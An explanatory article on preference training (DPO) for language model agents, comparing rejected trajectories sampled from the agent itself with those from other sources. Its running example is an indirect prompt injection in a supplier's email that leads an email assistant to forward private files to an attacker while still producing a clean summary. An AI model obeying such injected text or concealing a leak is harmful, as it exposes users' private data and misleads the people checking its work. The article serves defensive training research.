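# On-policy and off-policy rejected trajectories in agent preference training

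## Agents, trajectories and preference training

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling software tools such as an email client or a code interpreter and reading what they return. Developers usually train agents to imitate good examples of completed tasks. Some then add a second stage, preference training, which uses two attempts at the same task and makes the chosen attempt more probable relative to the rejected one. A rejected attempt is on-policy if it came from the same version of the model that the training update then changes, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as an earlier version, another model or a script. Researchers disagree about which source better teaches an agent to avoid the errors it would actually make, including unsafe ones.

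### An email assistant and its trajectories

A user might ask an email assistant with access to their inbox and files to summarise the latest message from a supplier. The message contains ordinary news about an order and, further down, an attacker's instruction to forward everything in the "Private" folder to an outside address. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in material that the agent retrieves, not in the user's request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same case at Google DeepMind, in which a user asks for a summary of unread emails and one of them induces the model to forward private messages to the email's sender. Such attacks are also standard test material. The benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024) combines 97 ordinary user tasks with 27 injected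 goals, one of which is to send a security code to the attacker's address.

Training on such an episode requires a step-by-step record of it. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses $s_h$ for the state, which is everything the agent has seen when it chooses its action $a_h$, and $o_h$ for the result the tool then returns. The state, action and result together form the next state. A trajectory is the full record, $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_H)$, where $x$ is the user's request. The policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the model seen as a probability distribution over actions in a given state, where $\theta$ is the model's trainable parameters.

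| Step | Trajectory to prefer | Trajectory to reject |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | The request and the list of tools | The same |
| $a_1$ | Open the supplier's message | The same |
| $o_1$ | The text of the message, injected sentence included | The same |
| $a_2$ | Write the summary and stop | List the files in "Private" |
| $o_2$ | None | The file names |
| $a_3$ | None | Forward the files to the outside address |
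| $o_3$ | None | Confirmation that the email went out |
| $a_4$ | None | Write the summary and stop |

The two trajectories diverge at state $s_2$, just after the agent has read the message. Both end with a good summary, so a user who looks only at the final answer would notice nothing wrong.

Whether an agent should avoid an action, such as forwarding files, depends on the state in which it would take that action. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built pairs of cases for an email assistant in which sending a reply is wrong when the user asked only for a summary and right when the user asked for a reply.

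### Why good examples are not enough

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good trajectories. For each one it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{h} \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h),$$

which means raising the probability of every action in the example, given the state before it. The examples come from several places. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, list human experts, stronger language models, the agent's own exploration, and groups of agents working together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, describe SFT on expert data as the way most language agents were trained at the time.

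This loss does not include the forwarding action. Probabilities sum to one, so making the summary more probable at $s_2$ must make something else less probable, but the loss does not specifically lower the probability of forwarding. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters more for language models than for classifiers. When a classifier has only a few labels, raising the probability of the right one almost inevitably lowers the probabilities of the wrong ones. A language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and outputs of length $L$ has $V^L$ possible outputs, so raising the probability of one has little effect on most of the others.

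They also measured the effect on Llama-7B, an early open model, using inputs that contained injections. Training only on the correct answers lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted answer to about −140. Preference training lowered it to about −300 without harming the correct answer. In contrast, when Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen replies in a dialogue dataset, the log-probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the chosen ones. The results probably differ because the chosen and rejected replies in the dialogue data are similar, as both answer the same person on the same subject, while the unwanted answer in the injection data belongs to a different task. An email assistant may unfortunately be closer to the dialogue case, since its good examples will include cases where a user really did want files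 forwarded.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent trained only on good trajectories also never observes the results of actions the expert did not take. The assistant in the example would never have seen a state in which it had already opened the private folder and could still stop.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, puts the rejected item into the loss. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model on people's comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to find a policy that scored well on it. That second stage maximised

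$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for output $y$ on input $x$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

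The best policy for this objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the input. DPO then borrows the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ is $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference of rewards enters, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

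$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

Each of the two terms in $m$ is an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is positive if training has made the output more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. If training has doubled the probability of the summary and halved that of forwarding, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are about 0.07 and −0.07, and the margin is about 0.14.

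The gradient, the direction in which one update moves the parameters, has one part that raises the log-probability of the chosen item and another that lowers that of the rejected item. Both parts are multiplied by $\beta$ and by a weight, $\sigma(-m)$. This weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1 and below 0.01 at 5, so a pair that the policy already separates well has almost no further effect. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the margin is negative and the weight rises towards 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

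The value of $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move before a pair stops affecting training. If the two log-ratios differ by 10, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a margin of 1, and the pair still contributes a substantial gradient. A $\beta$ of 0.5 gives a margin of 5, and the gradient is close to zero. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) used 0.1 for agents in a simulated web shop and a simulated science laboratory, and 0.5 for household tasks.

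### Every pair starts with a margin of zero

At the first update, the policy and the reference policy are the same model. Both log-ratios are zero, so the margin is zero, the weight is one half and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. This holds for every pair, whatever the source of the rejected item.

Suppose the rejected action at $s_2$ could be either a forwarding call that the assistant would make in one attempt out of five, or a clumsy scripted call that it would make once in a billion attempts. DPO assigns both the same starting loss and the same starting weight. Anyone training the model can see the difference in the raw probability $\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$, but dividing by the reference removes it from the loss. A falling loss later on doesn't reveal the difference either. It only shows that the policy has separated the chosen and rejected actions relative to the reference, which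 it can do just as well when the rejected action is a mistake it would almost never make. Training in several rounds does not change this if each round begins with a new reference. Song and colleagues copy the current policy into the reference at the start of every round, which returns all the margins to zero.

Changing the reference can restore some of the information. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compute the reference probabilities on the input *without* the injection, while the policy still receives the input with it. The starting margin then depends on how strongly the injected sentence shifts the undefended model towards the unwanted answer. If the shift in log-odds is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the starting weight is 0.88; if the injection makes no difference, the weight stays at 0.5. In their tests, this loss cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by a further factor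 of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO. The shift only partly measures realism, because an injection can make an answer much more likely and the model may still almost never give it.

### What a pair covers

The items $y^+$ and $y^-$ can be single actions. One fixes the state $s_2$ and compares writing the summary with listing the private files. They can also be whole trajectories, in which case the implicit reward is a sum over all the actions:

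$$\beta \sum_{h} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)}.$$

Both trajectories in the example open the message, so that action cancels out of the margin. Training penalizes every later action in the rejected trajectory, including the harmless summary at the end. This is one reason *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes supervision from whole trajectories as coarse.

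Tool results do not appear in the sum. The probability of a trajectory includes the probability of each tool result, but the tool behaves the same way whichever policy calls it, so these factors cancel between policy and reference. In practice developers mask the tokens of tool results, which means leaving them out of the loss while keeping them in the state. The masking matters in SFT too. Without it, the assistant would practise writing suppliers' emails, injected sentences included. (There are deliberate exceptions: Zhang and colleagues train agents to predict tool results, as a separate exercise in how the environment behaves.)

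Xiong and colleagues show that, even with the cancellation, the derivation of DPO carries over to whole trajectories only if the history fully determines each tool result, as it does for a code interpreter running a fixed program. When results vary by chance, the loss omits a term that remains in the derivation, and training is not guaranteed to lead to the best policy. A search over a live inbox could well be such a case.

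### Who should have produced the rejected side?

The mathematics doesn't determine where rejected outputs should come from, and developers have obtained them in quite different ways. To build the training pairs for *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues took an ordinary task, inserted the instruction from a second, unrelated task, and used the dataset's own answer to that second task as the rejected output, so no model had to make the mistake. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer financial questions with market-data tools. They fine-tuned a model on good trajectories, let it attempt new questions, and used its own inferior attempts as the rejected outputs.

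Cao and colleagues say this choice taught the model to avoid its own faults. In their 32-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts that ended without an answer fell from 43.9% after SFT to 5.8% after DPO. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. They compared DPO with SFT and with the untrained model, but not with DPO on rejected trajectories from another source, so the larger model's improvement could be due as much to using rejected examples at all as to their source.

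Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organise their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, around who produced the training trajectories. They argue that off-policy data can introduce behaviour that the model would not reliably produce by itself, while on-policy data corrects behaviour in the states that the model actually visits. The benefit of introducing new behaviour is clear for chosen trajectories but less obvious for rejected ones, since the assistant should not learn new ways to leak files, for example.

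A script can write the forwarding trajectory for the email assistant in seconds. The assistant may rarely forward files on its own, so collecting its own failures takes many attempts in a sealed test environment. Those failures may also look different from the scripted one. For example, the assistant might paste the contents of a private file into a polite reply to the supplier without ever using the forwarding tool. Learning to reject the scripted trajectory may not teach it to reject that one.

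## Where a rejected trajectory can come from

The scripted forwarding call and the private file pasted into a polite reply could each be the rejected trajectory in a pair for the email assistant. Developers can get such failures from five main sources. Three are the assistant's own attempts at different points in training, the fourth is another model's attempts, and the fifth is failures that someone writes or edits on purpose.

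### Five sources of failures

A fresh sample comes from the policy as it stands at the moment of the update. Developers run the current assistant on the supplier's message several times in a sealed test environment, use a run in which it leaks something as the rejected half of a pair, update the model on that pair, then discard the run and start again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this procedure online DPO, which generates several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, pairs the best with the worst, applies the DPO loss, and repeats this at every step. For agents this is slow, because every attempt takes many model calls and tool calls. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) timed a reinforcement learning method that needs fresh attempts for every update, and on simulated customer-service tasks each of its updates took 13.6 times as long as an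 SFT update.

A refreshed sample comes from the latest policy at the start of a training round and stays in use until the round ends. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train agents that answer research questions with web search and other tools. They run up to two rounds and collect new failures from the updated agent before each one. Chen and Yuille use five rounds. The failures match the policy at the first update of a round, but match it less closely as later updates change the policy. If the assistant stops using the forwarding tool halfway through a round and starts pasting files into replies instead, the remaining updates still penalise forwarding.

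A stale sample comes from an earlier version of the policy, usually the SFT model from which preference training starts. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a research agent, sampled several attempts at each task from the SFT model, kept the two best and two worst trajectories, and paired each of the best with each of the worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering. Like refreshed samples, stale samples are on-policy at the first update. The only difference is that they are not resampled later in training.

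The fourth source is another model's failure. For example, a weaker model might call a tool that does not exist, or a stronger one might leak a single line of a private file. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an Intel dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and LLaMA-13B wrote the rejected ones. The answers stay the same whichever model a developer trains on them. Developers can use such data with DPO because, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out, DPO does not rely on how the samples were generated.

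Finally, a person, a program or a model can write a failed trajectory or make one by editing a good trajectory. For the email assistant, a script could copy a good run and insert a forwarding call after the message has arrived. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same editing technique for models that answer questions about images, where developers insert false details into a correct description.

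Even a fresh sample may not be fully on-policy, because sampling settings change which tokens the model can produce and how often. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) sampled its on-policy answers with a temperature of 0.7, which favours tokens that are already likely, and a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 90%. If the token that begins the summary has a 95% probability and the token that begins a forwarding call has 5%, these settings never produce a forwarding call. An assistant deployed with looser settings could still make that error.

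### Two meanings of "on-policy"

Zhao and colleagues define learning as on-policy only when the current model sampled the trajectory, so even replayed attempts by earlier versions of the same model are off-policy. They distinguish this from whether reinforcement learning is offline or online, which depends on whether the dataset is fixed or the model keeps interacting with the environment during training.

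Other researchers define the term by probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, train models to describe images without inventing details, and call a response $y$ on-policy if

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I, P) > \epsilon,$$

where $I$ is the image, $P$ is the prompt and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. They take the definition from Yang and colleagues, who acknowledge that in reinforcement learning the term means "sampled from the current policy". Their reason for departing from it is that fine-tuning does not change a language model's sampling probabilities very much.

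This label stays the same throughout a training run because the reference policy is frozen. The failures in *OffSeeker* came from the SFT model that also served as the reference, so a typical failure counts as on-policy for the whole run. Judged by which model generated it, though, the same failure is off-policy from the second update onwards.

Both groups were thinking mainly of the chosen response. If the reference policy gives a chosen response almost no probability, making it common would incur a huge KL penalty. This argument does not apply to the rejected response, which training is supposed to make rarer. The threshold is still useful there because it shows whether the model has an error to unlearn.

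The threshold $\epsilon$ is hard to apply to a whole trajectory because token probabilities multiply. If an agent writes 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the trajectory has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, so almost any fixed $\epsilon$ would exclude the agent's own ordinary behaviour. Averaging per token avoids this. One such average is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Zhang, Li and colleagues discard pairs in which either response has a high perplexity, although their stated purpose is fluency.

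The two definitions give different results whenever models share a mistake. Suppose another company's assistant reads the supplier's message and pastes a private file into its reply, and this assistant would do the same in one attempt out of ten. The recorded failure is off-policy by provenance but on-policy by probability. Conversely, if developers run their own assistant 50,000 times and it deletes the inbox once, that trajectory is on-policy by provenance but off-policy by probability under any threshold above one in 50,000.

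When the goal is for an assistant to unlearn its own errors, how likely it is to make an error matters more than which model produced the example, since a shared mistake is worth rejecting whichever model made it first. But sampling from the current policy still has an advantage, because the samples contain each error roughly in proportion to how often the policy makes it. A probability threshold treats an error made in one attempt out of five the same as one made in one out of 500. It therefore helps to use "on-policy" only for trajectories sampled from the current policy, and to call an error "likely" when the agent gives it a high probability.

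Wording makes likelihood harder to measure. The other company's assistant may write its tool calls in a format that this one never uses, so the text of the failure would have a tiny probability even though the decision behind it is common. Chen and Yuille therefore treat two calls as the same action if the tool and arguments match, and during training they write both sides of each pair in several formats. When they left out the format variation, a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reworded tasks fell from 85.5% to 76.6%, while its accuracy on the original wording fell only from 90.9% to 88.0%.

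### Cases that fit neither label neatly

Chen and Yuille sample single actions from the agent at states that an expert reached, so the action is on-policy given the state, but the state itself is off-policy. Zhao and colleagues separate the two by asking how often a policy both reaches a state and takes a given action there. Suppose an expert looks up the sender's address before opening a message, and the assistant does so in one attempt out of 10,000. If the assistant would then forward files half the time, that error looks likely from the state alone, but it would occur in only one attempt out of 20,000. Li and colleagues reverse Chen and Yuille's approach by asking an expert for a better action at a state where their agent went wrong, and they call the result "semi-on-policy".

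Failures elicited by a special prompt are also hard to classify. Developers might tell the assistant to obey every instruction it finds in an email, record it forwarding the files, and then delete their added instruction, the hint, from the training example. The model being trained produced the action, but the action is strictly off-policy because it was sampled from $\pi(a \mid s, \text{hint})$ and training treats it as a sample from $\pi(a \mid s)$. Developers can check whether the action is likely without the hint by computing its probability under $\pi(a \mid s)$.

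In their work on images, Zhang and colleagues call their pairs "on-policy by definition" because the model wrote both responses. However, the model wrote each rejected response after being shown an image with added noise or a partly erased region, and training then pairs that response with the original image. By Zhang and colleagues' own threshold, such a response is on-policy only if the reference policy would also be reasonably likely to give it for the original image.

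There is still a good reason to remove the hint. *SafeBranch* (2026) studies agents in physical or simulated environments, where feedback from a critic leads the agent to a safer action, which becomes the chosen side. It compared training prompts with and without the feedback, and tested every model without it. Leaving the feedback in the training prompts lowered the headline score by 4 to 15 percentage points across three training schemes, presumably because the agents had learned to rely on a cue that was missing at test time. On the rejected side, the risk is instead that the agent may learn to avoid an error that only the hint had made likely.

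Editing one step of an agent's own trajectory produces a trajectory whose parts come from different sources. Suppose developers replace a harmless second action with a request to list the private files. The first action is still the assistant's own, but the second is scripted. If the developers keep the later actions from the original run, the assistant chose those actions in response to a different history. If they let the assistant continue from the edit, the later actions are sampled from the assistant, but from a state it might never have reached on its own. *StepGuard* (2026), which studies guardrails that check an agent's individual steps, kept the start of an unsafe trajectory and had the same model regenerate the rest under a prompt that told it to refuse or to continue safely. The regenerated steps therefore depend on both the fixed start and the special prompt.

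Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V make small corrections to their model's own answers, and regarded the corrected answers as off-policy. Before starting DPO, they fine-tuned the model on those corrections so that the new reference policy would assign them high probability. This makes the corrections on-policy by the probability definition, though they are still off-policy by provenance. The method makes sense only for chosen answers, because fine-tuning on a rejected trajectory would teach the assistant to forward files, which DPO would then have to train it not to do.

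Selecting among samples also changes the distribution of rejected actions. At each state, Chen and Yuille draw four actions from the agent, drop any that they cannot parse or that match the expert's, and reject the most probable of those left. In their mathematical appendix, they therefore give the selected error a separate distribution from the policy's. Suppose the assistant writes the summary, which is the expert's action, 70% of the time, forwards files 20% of the time and pastes a file into a reply 10% of the time. In a single draw, forwarding makes up 67% of errors. With four draws, the rule picks forwarding whenever it appears at least once, with probability $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$. It picks pasting only when pasting appears and forwarding does not, with probability $0.8^4 - 0.7^4 = 0.17$. Forwarding now makes up 78% of the rejected actions. Every rejected action is on-policy when sampled,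 but pasting makes up a smaller share of them than of the policy's errors.

### Source and severity

Choosing the lowest-scoring attempts, as in online DPO and *OffSeeker*, shifts the sample towards worse failures rather than more probable ones. How bad a failure is and which model produced it are separate properties. For example, the assistant itself could make a blatant error, such as forwarding the whole "Private" folder, and another model could make a subtle one, such as quoting one confidential price in an otherwise correct reply.

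In *Co-Evolving Agents*, Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's own failures are often too crude to teach it much. Their example is a shopping task that asks for a machine-washable curtain of a certain size for under $60. An agent trained on its own failures picked an early search result, selected the size and bought the curtain without checking whether it was washable or within budget. It received a reward of 0.50 out of 1. The researchers also trained a separate "failure agent" only on failed trajectories. This agent compared products and checked all the requirements before buying. It still failed, but received a reward of 0.75.

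They count a failure as a near miss if its reward exceeds 0.6. The failure agent produced more near misses on all three benchmarks, partly because it failed more often overall. The last two columns below, calculated from their figures, correct for this.

| Benchmark | Near misses, all attempts: ordinary agent | Near misses, all attempts: failure agent | Near misses, failures only: ordinary agent | Near misses, failures only: failure agent |
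|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 22.7% | 25.0% | 47% | 41% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated science) | 5.4% | 14.1% | 22% | 28% |
| InterCodeSQL (database queries) | 3.2% | 7.5% | 8% | 14% |

In the shopping task, the ordinary agent's failures were slightly more likely to be near misses than the failure agent's. The failure agent produced more near misses there because it failed more often. Its mistakes were typically closer to success only on the other two benchmarks.

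Reward is also a poor measure of harm, because a scorer that reads only the email assistant's summary would miss the forwarded files. A fair comparison of sources for unsafe errors would have to use failures that came equally close to completing the task and did equal damage.

### The chosen side has a source too

Every pair also needs a success, and that can come from the assistant or from elsewhere. This gives four combinations.

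| | Rejected: the assistant's own failure | Rejected: a failure from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: the assistant's own success** | The assistant summarises in one run and forwards files in another | The assistant summarises, and a script writes the forwarding call |
| **Chosen: a success from elsewhere** | A stronger model summarises, and the assistant forwards files | A stronger model summarises in one run and forwards files in another |

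*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats the chosen and rejected responses as coming from two separate distributions. An experiment that changes both distributions at once cannot show which change affected the result.

When the chosen and rejected answers in a pair come from different sources, the model can also learn the differences between the sources instead of the intended behavior. Wang and colleagues trained chat models for safety on pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer and the model itself wrote the rejected one. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, yet the models remained easy to attack. When the model wrote both answers, the loss fell slowly. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own by a wide margin, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned differences in style instead of safety.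 Similarly, if the stronger model opened every chosen trajectory with a stock phrase, an email assistant could learn to use the phrase and go on forwarding files.

The model wrote the rejected answers in both of those set-ups, so the comparison is between sources of the chosen answer. It provides no evidence on whether a model learns more from its own failures than from failures it didn't produce.

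Li and colleagues come closer to testing that with agents. They compared three pairings: expert successes with the agent's failures, expert successes with expert failures, and the agent's successes with its own failures. They did not test the agent's successes with expert failures, so their comparison of rejected sources covers only cases where an expert supplies the chosen action.

Some datasets combine several types of pair. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), where agents answer questions about videos, all the rejected trajectories come from the SFT model. The chosen trajectories can be the same model's successes, with verified trajectories from the first training stage as a fallback. The fallback is probably most common on the hardest questions, so any effect of the chosen trajectories' source would be difficult to separate from the effect of question difficulty.

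## The case for rejecting the agent's own mistakes

Two arguments favour taking the rejected trajectory in each preference pair from the agent being trained. First, making an action less likely removes more error if the agent often takes that action than if it almost never does. Second, the agent's early mistakes lead it into situations that expert trajectories do not contain, so developers have to run the agent to find out what it does there.

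### The argument from probability

Suppose the email assistant has just read the supplier's message. It writes the summary with probability 0.30, pastes a private file into a reply with probability 0.60, and does something else harmless, such as asking the user a question, with probability 0.099. The remaining 0.001 is the probability that it produces a particular forwarding call that a script wrote. Pasting the file is the assistant's own error, while the forwarding call is a foreign error, meaning one that comes from elsewhere and that the assistant would hardly ever make.

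The argument starts from the premise that, when two errors do similar damage, the one the agent makes more often matters more. Its next premise concerns what DPO does to a rejected action. A language model computes a score for each option, called a logit, and converts the logits $f$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{f(a)}}{\sum_b e^{f(b)}}.$$

The DPO margin depends on the policy only through $\log \pi(y^+) - \log \pi(y^-)$, which equals the difference in logits, $f(y^+) - f(y^-)$. Suppose, as a simplification, that training can move each action's logit independently. Each update then raises the chosen action's logit, lowers the rejected action's logit by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Because every pair starts with a margin of zero, that amount is the same whether the rejected action is a likely error or an unlikely one.

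Once training has raised the safe logit by 1 and lowered the rejected logit by 1, the probabilities are:

| Action | Before training | Own error rejected | Foreign error rejected | Safe action raised, nothing rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the summary (safe) | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Paste a private file (own error) | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Scripted forwarding call (foreign error) | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
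| Anything else | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.065 |

Rejecting the foreign error gives almost the same result as only raising the safe action's probability, because the forwarding call's probability was only 0.001 to begin with. With $\beta = 0.1$, the training loss is about 0.60 whichever error is rejected.

The last premise is that sampling finds the likely errors without anyone guessing them. A thousand samples from this assistant would contain about 600 pasted files and one forwarding call, while someone writing a script would have to think of the pasted file themselves.

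The premise about damage is not always true. Rejecting the forwarding call leaves the assistant with a much higher chance of pasting a file and a slightly lower chance of forwarding. That would be the better choice only if forwarding did more than about 300 times as much damage as pasting, which might be the case if the call sends a whole folder to an attacker and the pasted file reveals one price.

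Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues turned this argument into a training method in *WPO* (2024). They multiply each pair's DPO loss by the probabilities of its two responses under the current model. In the four-action example, the pair that rejects the agent's own error would get a weight of $0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.18$, and the pair that rejects the foreign error would get 0.0003. For long responses, they use the geometric average of the token probabilities, adjusted for how confident the model is at each token.

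They trained two chat models on about 63,000 pairs written by other models. The weighting raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-turbo from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for a Llama-3 model. When they tested each half of the weight separately, weighting pairs only by the probability of the rejected response did about as well as the full method, while weighting them only by the probability of the chosen response did worse, and in most settings worse than plain DPO.

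This is good evidence that rejected responses the current policy is likely to produce are more useful for training, at least in chat. It is weaker evidence about where those responses should come from, since the weights only change how much each pair counts. The weight is also a heuristic. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a proper correction would divide the current probability by the probability under the policy that generated the data, though the simpler weight still consistently improved on DPO in the paper's experiments.

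When Zhou and colleagues changed the source of both the chosen and rejected responses, the Llama-3 model learned more from its own samples, while the Mistral model did slightly better with other models' responses. They attribute the Mistral result to the low quality of the model's own samples, which training taught it to imitate. That explanation is about the chosen responses, and the experiment cannot confirm it because the rejected responses changed too.

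### The argument from states

The classic version of this argument comes from work on robots and game-playing programs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider an agent that imitates an expert but, in the states the expert visits, picks a different action with probability $\epsilon$. One wrong action can take it to a state unlike anything in its training data, where it is more likely to go wrong again. In the worst case it then errs at every remaining step. An error can first occur at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps, which gives

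$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 4. If one error never led to another, the extra cost would be about 0.2.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers first train the agent on the expert's trajectories. They then let the agent act, ask the expert what it would have done in each state the agent reached, add those answers to the dataset and retrain on everything collected so far. Several rounds of this produce an agent whose error rate is low in the states that it visits itself. If that rate is $\epsilon$, the bound becomes

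$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the assistant has only opened the private folder, the expert can stop there, so $u$ is small. If it has already sent the files, the expert can't get them back, so $u$ is large. In the worst case $u$ grows as large as $T$, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

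Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race, a program that imitated a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the imitating program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data never included the right move for a player standing next to one.

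Language model agents also drift from the experts they imitate. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues compared the histories of software agents with those of their expert. The gap narrowed briefly over the first ten turns, widened sharply until about turn 30 and then kept growing. The researchers then had an agent start each task and hand over to the expert at a random turn, and they trained on the expert's part of the successful runs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 961 of these runs and 961 ordinary expert runs scored 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 36.0% when trained on 3,000 ordinary expert runs.

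In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) let the agent and expert take turns at random, with the expert acting less often as training went on. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way reached 29.8% on the same benchmark, compared with 23.4% after SFT. A method in which the agent acted alone and an expert model supplied the training signal reached 26.2%. The researchers suggest that a weak agent acting alone often gets lost too early to reach any state worth learning from, so even this argument does not support using purely on-policy data at the start of training.

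None of these methods uses a rejected action. DAgger's dataset contains only states and the expert's action for each one, so the argument from states is about where to collect training examples, not what to reject there. It indirectly supports rejecting the agent's own mistakes because, in a state the agent has reached by itself, the wrong action that most needs correcting is the one the agent is likely to take, so the argument from probability applies again.

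However, a failed trajectory on the rejected side cannot replace DAgger's data. Suppose the assistant opens the private folder and then forwards the files. Rejecting the whole run does not teach it that it could still have stopped after opening the folder. To teach that, the chosen trajectory has to start with the folder already open. Developers could also let the assistant reach that state and then insert a scripted error as the rejected action. This would satisfy the argument from states even though the error was not the assistant's own.

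When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter model to imitate the agent's part of each run, its score fell from 40.0%, their best result, to 31.8%, barely above the 31.2% it had before this training. This suggests that the states the agent reached were useful for training, but that imitating its actions there was not. Lauffer and colleagues did not test whether training the model to reject those actions would help.

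### Early tests of fresh samples and rejected responses

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic study of whether it helps to train on fresh samples from the model, and whether it helps to use a "negative gradient", a part of the update that lowers the probability of bad responses. DPO has a negative gradient, unlike SFT.

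They began with a bandit problem, a toy task with a single decision, in which a model writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and receives a known reward. The best-rewarded tokens were rare under the starting policy in one version and common in the other. They then trained language models towards artificial goals for answer length. "Min Length" rewarded short answers, and "Mode Length" rewarded answers close to the average length in the dataset. "Skew Length" also rewarded short answers, but its preference data consisted mostly of answers much shorter than the model's own. Finally, they used two ordinary chat datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

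To test the effect of fresh samples, the researchers varied how many responses the model generated before each round of updates. With larger batches, more of the updates used samples from an outdated version of the model. To test the effect of the negative gradient, they trained with and without it on fixed data.

| Test | Best responses under the starting policy | Effect of fresher samples | Effect of a negative gradient |
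|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, first version | Rare | Clearly faster learning | Clearly better |
| Bandit, second version | Common | Smaller gain | Smaller gain |
| Min Length | Rare | Better | Better |
| Skew Length | Rare | Better, by a wider margin | Better |
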